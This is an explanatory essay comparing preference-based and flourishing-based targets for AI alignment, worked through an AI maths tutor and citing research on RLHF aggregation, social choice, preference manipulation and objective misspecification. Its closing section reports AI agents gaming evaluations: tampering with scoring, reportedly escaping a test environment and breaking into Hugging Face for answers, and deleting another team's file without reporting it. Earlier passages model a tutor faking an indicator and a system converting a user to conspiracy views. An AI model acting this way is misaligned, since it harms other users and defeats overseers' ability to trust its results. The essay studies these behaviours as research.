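Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins against other answers drawn at random. The proof assumes unlimited data, spread evenly over all pairs of answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

Borda count can help a minority. Suppose the developer adds answer C, written entirely in the minority language. The sixty rank A first, then B, then C. The forty rank B first because the exam is in the common language, then C, then A.

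| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A wins** | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **B wins** | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| **C wins** | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest score, although sixty pupils still prefer A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. But B won only because somebody included C, which nobody ranks first. A language model usually writes the candidate answers, so the result can depend on which ones it produces, including whether several are near-copies of each other. Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before training. A then beats both B and C and has the highest score again.

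A practical reward model scores answers by features they share, so it can't adjust one score without changing others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model, fitted to complete data, can score one answer below another even though every rater prefers the first. Perfect unanimity is rare, but every standard voting rule gets that case right.

### How much welfare can pooling lose?

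Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by "distortion". They divide the best average utility that any model could achieve by the average utility that the trained model achieves, and take the worst case. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and raters follow the noisy-choice formula. If each rater makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

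(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

With β at 1, this ratio is 1.08, so the best method always keeps at least 92% of the achievable welfare. With β at 10, it is 5, and four fifths of the welfare may be lost. The possible loss grows when people click more reliably on the option they prefer, because their clicks then give less information about how strongly they prefer it.

RLHF falls short of the best method, and for large β its worst case is at least about twice as bad. If the model must also stay close to its original version, the worst case grows exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, it has no limit. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) reports that the possible loss is also unlimited for any voting rule that uses only rankings, involves no randomness, and assumes nothing about utilities. These are all worst cases, so they don't show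 that an ordinary chatbot loses four fifths of the achievable utility.

Nash learning from human feedback does best on this measure. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. Between A and B, however, it always gives A, because A wins the vote. Its guarantee covers the average over everyone but does not protect any particular group.

Asking each person for more than one comparison would help. Halpern and colleagues explain that with only one comparison per person, developers can't tell an indifferent population from one split into halves with strong, opposing preferences. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. How long a rater takes to decide also gives some indication of how strongly she feels.

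Measuring the intensity of preferences lets a preferentist fix the sixty-forty case, but it doesn't protect a much smaller minority. Suppose the developer knows every pupil's gain exactly and adds the gains up, in line with Harsanyi's theorem. If only five pupils in a hundred speak the minority language, A is worth 95 and B is worth 50, so A has the higher total. With these gains, any minority below about 9% loses. Protecting a minority that small requires a different rule for combining people's gains.

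### Raising the floor

One alternative is maximin, which maximises the welfare of whoever is worst off. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language-model training. In the paper's film-review example, a majority of raters wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text. A model trained on the pooled comparisons wrote very positive text and ignored length. The paper's method sorts raters into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest.

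Maximin helps whoever has least, and that may not be the minority. Suppose the tutor can mix A and B, and we count only the pupils' gains. Majority pupils can gain at most 1, so giving A 91% of the time maximizes the lowest gain. That is more often than the RLHF tutor gave it. The result reverses if we count how well pupils are doing overall. Say the majority pupils start at 20 and the minority pupils at 5. Answer A leaves the minority at 5, while B raises them to 15 and leaves the majority at 20, so maximin picks B. Ratings can't supply those starting levels, because a fitted reward measures only differences between answers. A developer would have to get them from another source, such as school records.

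A welfare floor is a weaker requirement than maximin. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from their own choices between language models' answers, then calculated how each person would fare under different ways of combining those preferences. Some people would do worse under RLHF than with a model that chose at random. The same was true when the model maximised total welfare with perfect knowledge of the estimated preferences.

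A floor prevents this by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it, and maximin is the special case where the floor is as high as possible. Average welfare fell as Wojtowicz and colleagues raised the floor, mainly because protecting a few people left everyone else worse off. The calculation treats those few the same whether they are a neglected minority or have the kind of malicious preferences that Harsanyi wanted to exclude.

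### Different answers for different people

The obvious solution for the hundred pupils is to give A to the sixty and B to the forty, which is worth 460, more than any shared answer. Dividing pupils this way is harder when groups overlap, since one pupil can be a minority-language speaker, a beginner and hard of hearing. Twenty such yes-or-no traits produce over a million combinations, far too many to train a model for each.

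Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, found a less demanding method. It keeps one set of answer probabilities per group, gives each user a weighted mix of the sets for her groups, and updates those sets whenever she makes a comparison. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person and six overlapping groups. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 when Nash learning served everyone the same mix, meaning that it got roughly 93% of what its own best fixed mix would give it, rather than 78%. Population-wide training raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than if their coffees had been picked at random. In a second test, a language model played people with sixteen different backgrounds and rated explanations of why the sky is blue.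 The gap was wider there, at 1.07 against 1.36.

Coffee is an easy case, because one person's cup doesn't change anyone else's. The method also requires someone to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to each. A minority nobody has thought of gets no guarantee of its own, and some pupils may have good reasons not to tell a school what language they speak at home.

Researchers who work on "pluralistic alignment" want models to reflect disagreement instead of averaging it away. *Position* describes three versions. An Overton pluralist tutor, named after the Overton window (the range of views a society considers reasonable), would show both explanations. A distributional tutor would match the population and give A 60% of the time, so a minority pupil would usually get the explanation she can't follow. A steerable tutor would let her choose, which is clearly the best of the three for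 homework. *Position* would allow this variation because it treats language as a surface matter that its minimum standards leave open, even though the language determines whether the forty pupils learn any algebra.

### What Arrow and Sen proved

Some decisions have to be the same for everyone, and two famous theorems limit how well any rule can make them. The economist Kenneth Arrow published his in 1951. It concerns rules that turn people's rankings of at least three options into one group ranking. Arrow asked for a rule that meets these conditions:

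- It works for any rankings that people might have, and it always produces a complete and transitive group ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

He proved that for any finite group of two or more people, no rule meets them all.

Borda count breaks the condition about pairs. If the sixty pupils moved C above B and changed nothing else, B's score would fall from 70% to 40% and A would overtake it, although nobody had changed her mind about A and B. Majority votes on each pair satisfy that condition, but they can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

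Arrow's theorem applies to methods that combine people's rankings. Harsanyi's sum avoids the theorem by using the strength of people's preferences, but this works only if one person's strength of preference can be compared with another's. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when preference strengths have no such common scale.

In the same year, Sen proved that even a minimal amount of liberty can conflict with unanimous preferences. Suppose at least two people each have the final say over one pair of options, such as whether they read a certain book. Suppose also that society never picks an option if everyone prefers another available option. No rule can meet both requirements and still leave society an option to choose for every possible set of individual rankings.

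His example involves two men, one of them a prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man most wants the prude to be made to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides about his own reading, only the other man reads the book, even though both would prefer that only the prude read it.

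The conflict comes from preferences about other people's lives, which the textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls "nosy preferences". Minorities often face them. For example, majority families may want minority pupils to speak the common language with each other, and a system that adds up all preferences will count that wish many thousands of times.

Neither theorem applies to Nussbaum's thresholds. They depend on what people can actually do and be, so there are no preference rankings to combine, and a nosy preference has no weight against anyone's basic capabilities. But someone has to write the standard, and a system that follows it may refuse something that everyone affected wants. Thresholds also don't determine whom to help first when there isn't enough for everyone. The inequality-averse formula of Heitzig and Potham would fill that gap.

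Arrow's problem arises again if a committee chooses the list by ranking several drafts, because the committee's voting rule can't meet all his conditions either. Halpern and colleagues point out that the written constitutions companies use to train models also come from combining people's preferences.

### Harmony and dissent

Whether Confucian harmony protects a minority depends on what happens to people who disagree, since harmony is not a formula for combining people's preference rankings.

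The classical sources treat dissent as part of harmony. The minister Yan Zi compared harmony to a soup while criticising a courtier who agreed with everything the duke said. He explained that when a ruler approves a flawed plan, a good minister improves it by pointing out the flaw. He likened constant agreement to seasoning water with water, which nobody would want to eat. By that standard, two languages in a classroom both contribute to its harmony, and a tutor that gradually removes one of them damages that harmony.

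But the dissenter may have no power beyond speaking. *Analects* 4.18 advises children to correct their parents gently and, if the parents don't listen, to stay respectful and not rebel. A minority in that position depends on the majority's willingness to listen. Modern uses of "harmony" can be harsher. It is among the official values that China's AI rules require providers to uphold, and Chinese internet users joke that a censored post has been "harmonised".

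Developers can build in conformity too. *PICACO*, which counts conformity among the Confucian values, reserves self-direction for "modern liberalism".

A tutor's logs may not show whether quiet minority pupils feel at home or have given up. A school would learn more by checking whether minority families ever object, whether their objections have changed anything, and whether their children suffered as a result. If the school can't name one change that came from such an objection, these pupils are probably conforming rather than feeling at home.

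### Whose needs are on the list?

When a threshold applies to every person, ninety-five pupils can't outvote five who are below it. But the threshold protects only what is on the list, and language is not one of Nussbaum's ten headings. A pupil who wants lessons in her own language would have to argue that she needs them for thought or affiliation, and an official could answer that she can think and make friends in the common language.

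Some disabled people object that a single list of capabilities treats one kind of body and mind as the standard. Nussbaum's list, for instance, includes the use of the senses, but many Deaf people see themselves as a linguistic minority and don't consider deafness a deficit. Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe intellectual disabilities, has criticised theories that tie human dignity to abilities her daughter will never have.

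Nussbaum argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that the list of capabilities should be the same for everyone because disabled people are equal citizens, and a shorter list for them would give governments an excuse to do less. In her view, society owes extra help to anyone who needs it to reach a threshold, and a guardian can exercise some capabilities on that person's behalf. This is a strong argument against neglect, but it is weaker for a Deaf pupil who is fluent in sign language, since an official who reads the list literally might offer her a hearing device when she asked for a tutor who signs.

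Cultural minorities object that an American philosopher's list may impose one culture's idea of a good life on everyone else. Nussbaum answers in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that she keeps the items abstract so that each society can interpret them differently, and that the list protects religion and association. She also points out that the people who speak for a tradition are often its powerful men, and that women inside it may want things those men call foreign. Her critics can reply that the theory of adaptive preferences makes it too easy to dismiss women who don't want those things.

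Nussbaum's answer works well for someone who wants more freedom within her group, or wants to leave it. It works less well for goods that people can only have together. A pupil's ability to use a language, for example, depends on whether other children learn it. Checking one person at a time against Nussbaum's list may not reveal a problem until the pupil has nobody left to speak the language with.

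### The bystander in the corner

An assistant can also harm people by serving somebody else well. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. Both people were trying to reach their own squares. One version of the assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, meaning how much the user's actions over the next three steps affected what happened. Another tried to infer the user's goal and help with it, and neither version took the bystander into account.

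The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. They counted the bystander as disempowered if her actions had less influence than they would with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Layouts with disempowerment: maximising the user's empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment: inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
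| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant stayed on the bystander's target square. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because freeing her never helped the user. Freezing the bystander produced the highest rate. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated her movements as noise and froze her to remove it, whereas the other version already expected her to move.

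Another assistant maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original empowerment-maximising assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. Users reached their goals significantly less often with the new assistant.

The experiment uses tiny simulated worlds, and the bystander never complains or changes her behaviour. But it does separate the question of what an assistant should aim at from the question of whose interests it should count. When the assistant aimed at its user's freedom instead of her immediate goal, the harm to the bystander sometimes shrank but never disappeared. Giving everyone a personal assistant wouldn't necessarily solve this, since the assistants may compete. The researchers mention a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the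 scarce meeting rooms. In a school, an AI tutor that works better in the majority language might help its users take most of the appointments with the only mathematics teacher.

### Two languages in one school system

Suppose 50,000 of the million pupils speak the minority language at home. The language in which one pupil reads homework explanations doesn't affect what other pupils see, so there is no reason to pool their preferences. The tutor should let each pupil choose a language and switch at any time, including in the middle of a problem.

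Somebody still has to pay for a tutor that is good in both languages, and there the size of each language group matters again. It would help to require that no group learn less with the tutor than it did before. The school system would have to check each group's results separately. If the minority's exam marks fell by ten points and nobody else's changed, the overall average would drop by only half a point, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a bad year.

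Class discussions, group projects and the final exam are harder, because pupils share them. In a vote, the common language would always win. A capability threshold would require that every pupil can learn mathematics and later take part in the wider society, which probably means teaching everyone the common language, with extra help for those who start behind. It might also require teaching the smaller language to all who want it, but only if the list of required capabilities includes that, so speakers of the smaller language need a real part in writing the list. A Confucian teacher might mix the groups and ask bilingual pupils to explain things to the others. That could work well, provided those pupils are free to refuse and do their own work.

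The language that the minority pupils speak among themselves at break time is their own business. Majority families may well wish the pupils used the common language, but the tutor shouldn't count that wish, however many families share it.

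## How does each target weigh the present against the long run?

Any target based on preferences has two gaps. Future people have a large stake in what AI systems do now, but nobody can collect their ratings. An AI tutor can ask a pupil which language she wants to be taught in, for example, but it can't ask her grandchildren, who will live with the school system's effect on the smaller language. The people who can answer also change their minds, sometimes because of the system that asks them.

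Developers could guess what future people will want. Most will presumably want clean water and good health, but many of their other wants will depend on how we bring up their parents, so guessing those wants partly means choosing them. Our choices also affect who will exist. Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries everyone alive may be someone who wouldn't have existed without it. If the policy left those people poor, it didn't make them worse off, because they wouldn't otherwise have been born. A capability threshold avoids this puzzle because it requires that whoever exists can read and see a doctor, without comparing their lives to the ones they would have had under a different policy.

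Keswani, Cousins and colleagues found in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) that living people's preferences can shift within two weeks. They asked 404 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. When the same pair came up again, participants changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some had simplified their reasoning to consider fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. An AI system should follow a considered change of mind and ignore one caused by tiredness, but it can't easily distinguish them from choices alone.

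### Bob before and after

A system can also score well by changing what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one reward function scores everything the system does. In their version, the reward function depends on a person's state of mind, which can change at every step, partly because of the system. The designer therefore has to choose which reward function to use when scoring the system.

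In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would initially score this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original preferences.

| Whose preferences count | Score for three doses | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Converts him, because the later doses repay the first |
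| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Converts him, and even a single dose would pay |
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leaves him alone |

Serving Bob's initial preferences fails in other cases, though it seems safe. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it will keep him one and pull him back if he begins to doubt. Retraining the system may not help, because by then he may ask for more of the same. A therapy chatbot that serves a patient's initial preferences could likewise encourage the unhealthy thinking he came in with. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

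Carroll and colleagues think current training methods resemble these flawed objectives. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks over time serve the preferences users have at each moment. RLHF is closer to serving final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and flattery can affect their judgement. Planning over a shorter period doesn't solve the problem. A system that looks only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, but it may still choose clickbait, which is rewarded immediately and reduces trust later.

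One paper compares eight objectives for an AI system, including one that counts the preferences a person would have developed without the system. Another lets the system act only if every possible version of that person would prefer the result to having no system. Each of the eight either encourages the system to influence people in unwanted ways or makes it so cautious that it often does nothing.

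Suppose, with the same numbers, that a pupil dreads algebra but enjoys it once a tutor gets her through the first lesson. Most people would want the tutor to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. So a full record of what someone wanted, and when, isn't enough to distinguish teaching from propaganda.

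The later paper *Constructive Alignment* tries to supply the missing distinction by regulating how AI changes people's preferences. Changes should be coherent, grounded in evidence, endorsed on reflection and limited to guard against manipulation. These conditions are sensible, but a simple limit on how fast preferences may change would slow the pupil's progress as much as it would slow Bob's conversion. It is also hard to test whether people endorse a change on reflection when the AI has influenced that reflection.

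### Wants that a system produces

Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that satisfying a preference a system has induced is not the same as flourishing. A platform can learn which moods keep people engaged, intensify the wants it can satisfy, and make leaving painful. A personal AI agent can pursue someone's stated goal while gradually narrowing her ability to change it. In both cases, satisfaction may rise while the person loses control of her life. Ruan therefore asks whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can revise their aims, and have a say in governing the system.

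Parents and teachers induce most of the preferences anyone has, so being induced can't be enough to make a preference suspect. Ruan's conditions matter more than where a preference came from. The algebra pupil can drop the subject at eighteen and will know what she is giving up, while Bob may have learned to distrust anyone who could correct him. A preferentist could use the same conditions to define informed preferences, but would then be judging how a person came to want something as well as whether she gets it.

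### A benefit a century away

Even if developers knew what future people will want or need, they would have to decide how much it counts. Economists often discount future benefits by a fixed percentage a year. At 3%, a benefit of 100 that arrives in a century has a present value of

100 / 1.03¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5.2

so it counts for about 5% of what it would count for today. At 1% it would count for 37%.

One common way to justify a rate r is Frank Ramsey's rule:

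r = δ + ηg

Here δ is pure impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If δ is 0, η is 1.5 and g is 2%, the discount rate is 3% even without impatience. People a century from now would be about seven times as rich, so an extra dollar would matter to them about a twentieth as much as it does to us.

With a preference target, a person's impatience can justify discounting later benefits within her own life. If a pupil prefers a free evening now to a better mark in June, a system that serves her current preferences has to count that. But her impatience is no reason to give other people's lives less weight. A target that included future people's preferences equally would need a different reason for discounting, such as the chance that those people will never exist. A target that counted only living people's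 preferences would protect the future only as much as living people care about it.

With a flourishing target, economic growth justifies discounting future money but not future literacy. Being unable to read will be as serious for a child in 2126 as it is now, however rich her neighbours are. The remaining reason to discount literacy is the risk that the benefit never arrives. If that risk is 0.1% a year, the benefit keeps about 90% of its value after a century.

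Heitzig and Potham make impatience an axiom of their measure of long-term power but don't specify how strong it should be. A programmer who entered a discount factor of 0.97 a year would be choosing an annual discount rate of about 3%, perhaps without noticing.

### Ancestors, revolutions and clean air

For Confucians, duties to future people don't depend on what those people will prefer. They see the family as including its dead and its unborn, and each generation receives something from its ancestors and owes something to its descendants. Mencius told a king to keep fine nets out of the ponds and have trees cut only in season, so that fish and timber would not run out (1A3). He also called having no descendants the worst way to fail one's parents (4A26), a view that puts heavy pressure on anyone who can't or doesn't want to have children.

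In Confucian ethics, concern for others weakens as the relationship grows more distant, but not merely because they live in the future. This gives little guidance about strangers' great-grandchildren, the people a long-lived AI system will mostly affect. A ruler's duty to care for the people as a whole could cover them, and a public AI system might take on a similar role.

Marx's theory of history is more troubling. He thought capitalism had to build up industry before communism could work, and that it did so by using up workers who would never see the result. This can be read as only an explanation of what happened, but someone who believes in communism may treat it as permission, as the Soviet leadership did when it took grain from starving peasants in the early 1930s to pay for industrialisation. The Manifesto's formula about the free development of each doesn't clearly forbid this, because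 it describes the society that comes afterwards. Marx wrote in the third volume of *Capital* that no society owns the earth and that each must hand it on in better condition, but he never set a limit on what one generation may have to give up for the next.

Amartya Sen comes closer to setting one. In *The Idea of Justice*, he defines sustainable development as preserving, and where possible expanding, people's freedoms today without compromising the ability of later generations to have similar or greater freedom. Preserving their standard of living isn't enough, because if future people can't breathe fresh air, making them rich doesn't restore that freedom. Ruan takes a similar view and rejects unlimited trade-offs between generations, including those in which a large gain for one hides a severe loss to another.

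### How much can the future demand?

Critics of collective targets worry that the future will always outweigh the present. Suppose the school system could use this year's lessons to test unproven versions of the tutor. Each of the million pupils would lose 50 units of benefit, and each pupil in every later year would gain 1. If year groups stay the same size, an undiscounted sum favours the plan once more than fifty later groups have benefited. With enough later groups, it would favour the plan however much this year's pupils lost.

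Discounting at 3% reduces the combined value of all later years to about 33 units per pupil, so the plan fails. But a loss of 30 units would still be acceptable, even if it left this year's pupils unable to read. John Rawls complained that such devices "simply mitigate the consequences of mistaken principles", as quoted in HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice*. *Intertemporal Justice* replies that discounting is unjust only when combined with adding up each generation's utility separately. That seems to support Rawls, who wanted to stop adding up utilities.

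Rawls asks what people would agree to save for later generations if they didn't know which generation they belonged to. He also stipulates that they all belong to the same one, which creates what Mogensen, in *The good news about just saving*, considers the deepest obstacle. Their agreement can't change what earlier generations left them, so they have no reason to save if they want only the largest share for themselves. Rawls first responded by assuming that they care about their descendants. He later asked them to choose a rule that they would want all previous generations to have followed.

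Under Rawls's principle, saving can stop once it has achieved its purpose. *The Oxford Handbook of Intergenerational Ethics* (2021) contrasts the principle with the utilitarian theory of optimal growth and describes its aim as creating and maintaining just institutions, with generations sharing the burden fairly. Paden, in *Rawls's Just Savings Principle and the Sense of Justice*, compares future generations to outsiders whom we should help to become members of a just society. Today's pupils would therefore owe later ones schools that work, but wouldn't have to give up their own education to make a good tutor slightly better. The principle doesn't give a savings rate, though, and a poor country could still face heavy demands before its institutions are secure.

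Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, raises a more extreme version of the worry in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He criticizes total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest sum of well-being among all sentient beings and which he thinks has too much influence at AI companies. If AI systems turn out to be sentient and can produce more pleasure than humans from the same resources, maximizing that sum might require giving them almost everything. He cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that discusses a compromise in which such beings receive 99.99% of resources. He also imagines the public voting to keep humans in control. A utilitarian developer might see that vote as a disastrous "lock-in" and release AI systems that could overrule it.

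Hendrycks's evidence about what developers would do is weak. It includes marriages, a shared house and one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. Hendrycks acknowledges that perhaps none of the people he names endorse extinction. A total utilitarian also has good reasons to want humans in control, since an AI with the wrong goals wouldn't maximise anyone's well-being and nobody knows whether machines feel anything.

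The logical point holds for unlimited sums, but not for collective flourishing in general. Harsanyi's sum of preferences has the same weakness if the preferences of billions of AI systems count. A capability threshold for everyone alive now limits how much they can be required to sacrifice for future people, but it doesn't settle whom to put first when present and future people can't all reach it.

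Hendrycks instead suggests Eigenism, a theory in which a person's concern for others depends on how closely connected they are to her. It resembles the Confucian view that we owe more to those close to us. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that the theory could make you matter to yourself 360 billion times more than a foreign stranger does. Eigenism would probably also give distant future generations very little weight. If an AI system applied Eigenism from its own position, it might care most about systems like itself, so developers would have to specify whose connections it should use.

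### Fixing today's idea of the good

Limits on sacrifice don't protect future people from our mistakes about what is good. A tutor built in 1900 to promote flourishing might have taught girls to sew and boys to do algebra, and most experts would have approved. A preference target could also entrench this mistake. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems that match past preferences could anchor people to old values and slow moral change across a whole society.

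One response is to keep options open. Heitzig and Potham's system has an extra reason to ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, because waiting lets people change their minds. Ruan likewise counts a wider range of good futures as a benefit of a decision, which is an argument for keeping the smaller language alive.

But nobody can preserve every option. A child who grows up in one language can't also grow up in all the others, and money spent keeping one possibility open can't also be spent treating someone who is ill today. Some options are also worth closing for good. Few people would want an AI system to preserve the possibility of bringing back slavery in case preferences change. We need some view of the good to decide which options matter, and that view may be mistaken too.

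Preserving people's ability to notice and correct such mistakes is more promising. Laukkonen and colleagues recommend continual adaptation and many legitimate centres of oversight, so that no single institution decides what flourishing means. Adopting the tutor's standard only for a fixed term would help, but in twenty years some school board members will have grown up with the tutor and may take its idea of a good education for granted. The school system could let some districts use different tutors or none, as long as every child still learned to read and count. That would cost more, and some districts would choose badly. But the board could compare those districts' former pupils with its own, and some of the adults at its meetings would have learned to want a different kind of education.

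## Which target does less damage when it is specified wrongly?

Comparing school districts can show that a tutor's idea of education was wrong, but only after many pupils have grown up with it. So it matters how much harm a mistaken target does before anyone corrects it.

Some mistake in specifying either target is almost certain. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare designing an AI system's objective to drafting a contract. They call a system misaligned whenever its reward function differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. Contracts have gaps because drafters make errors, can't enforce some terms and can't spare the effort to think of everything, and people who write objectives have the same problems.

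### Four kinds of mistake

The designers of the tutoring program could leave something out, such as whether pupils can still talk with their grandparents in the smaller language. They could include everything that matters but get the weights wrong, so that saving a minute counts for more than understanding fractions. They could choose a bad measure, such as using star ratings to measure how much a pupil learned. Or they could have a wrong theory of what is good for children, like the designers in 1900 who would have taught girls to sew. A wrong theory is especially hard to detect because the records will show the tutor meeting the standard its designers set.

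The preferentist view that whatever a pupil wants is good for her is also a theory, and it may be wrong. Letting each pupil set her own standard does not remove that risk.

### The good that nobody mentioned

Suppose a pupil's welfare is the sum of the square roots of three goods: quick help, exam marks and her command of her family's language. Each extra unit of a good then helps her less than the one before. The school has a budget of 12 units to divide among the three goods. She starts with 4, 3 and 2 units, so her welfare is 2 + 1.73 + 1.41, or 5.15.

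A tutor that maximises only quick help and exam marks gives its student 6 of each and none of the third good, which is worth 4.90. The best division, 4 of each, is worth 6.00.

She doesn't get worse off straight away. The tutor can first use the 3 units that nobody was using, which brings her to 5, 5 and 2, for a welfare of 5.89. After that it has to take from the language, and her welfare falls, but it stays above 5.15 until about 96% of the language has gone. A school that compared her with pupils from before the tutor arrived would see an improvement until nearly all of the language had gone.

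In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a machine with limited resources whose objective covers only some of the goods a person cares about. They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every good outside its objective ends up at its minimum, because until then the machine can convert more of that good into goods the objective covers.

That alone doesn't make people worse off than before. If the pupil had started with 3, 3 and 1, worth 4.46, she would gain from the same incomplete objective. Harm is guaranteed only if two more conditions hold. First, increasing any good far enough must be either impossible or harmful overall, which is usually true when extra units help less and less. Second, some omitted good must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. The machine then eventually pushes welfare below any given level, whichever optimisation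 method it uses.

In the tutor example, language can't fall below zero, so the loss is limited. If we replace the square roots with logarithms, which suit goods like food, losing the third good completely is infinitely bad.

The proof also assumes that the machine pursues a fixed objective to the end and that nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe true welfare as one person's preferences, but the mathematics would be the same for a flourishing standard. Under either target, the tutor would sacrifice the family's language for marks if its objective left the language out. A preference target could leave it out because no rater ever compared a tutor that keeps the language alive with one that doesn't, and a flourishing target could leave it out because language is not one of Nussbaum's ten headings.

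The same example can show what the other mistakes cost.

| Mistake | What the tutor does | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gives 4 units of each good | 6.00 |
| Doubling the weight of the first good | Gives 8, 2 and 2 | 5.66 |
| Leaving out the third good | Gives 6, 6 and 0 | 4.90 |
| Measuring the third good with an indicator that costs a quarter as much to fake | Gives 2, 2 and 0, and spends the other 8 units on faking | 2.83 |
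| Counting the third good when it is worth nothing | Gives 4 units of each | 4.00, when 4.90 was possible |

Using an indicator that the tutor can fake does far more damage here than leaving the good out, because the tutor spends two thirds of the budget on appearances. The school would also see a reported score of 8.49, higher than any honest tutor could reach.

The order depends on the numbers, though. If the designers multiply the first good's weight by ten instead of two, welfare falls to 4.12. Weights matter even more when the objective ignores diminishing returns. A tutor that maximised the sum of the three goods, with the first weighted 1% more than the others, would put all 12 units into the first, and true welfare would be 3.46.

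### What users click and what they say they want

Social media feeds show what can happen when a company measures preferences badly. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. At the time, Twitter's main feed ranked posts by predicting user actions such as replying, reposting and lingering. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten posts in that feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They showed the user both sets in a mixed order and asked, among other things, whether the user wanted to see posts like these.

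Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked posts slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political posts it picked 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political posts were much angrier, and users felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts from the engagement feed. Twitter had found in its own experiments that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. By that measure, users preferred the engagement feed, even though they didn't want the political posts in it.

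A preferentist can reply that the company should have asked people what they wanted. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten posts each user rated highest. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other side and fewer posts that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So a better measure of preferences fixed one problem but left another, because users preferred to hear from people who agreed with them. Whether that is a fault depends on what a political feed is for, which we can't learn from the ratings.

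When the researchers broke ties between equally rated posts in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and users didn't see more posts from their own side. That is encouraging, since users lost almost nothing they asked for. But the simulation had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, and it covered one moment on one site. We can't tell from the study whether anyone's opinions changed for long.

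### Agents that cheat

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can also exploit a bad measure. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published how often leading models did so. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. It also reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test.

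One of Gray Swan's agents had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. A score based only on the space freed would count this as a success despite the harm to the other team.

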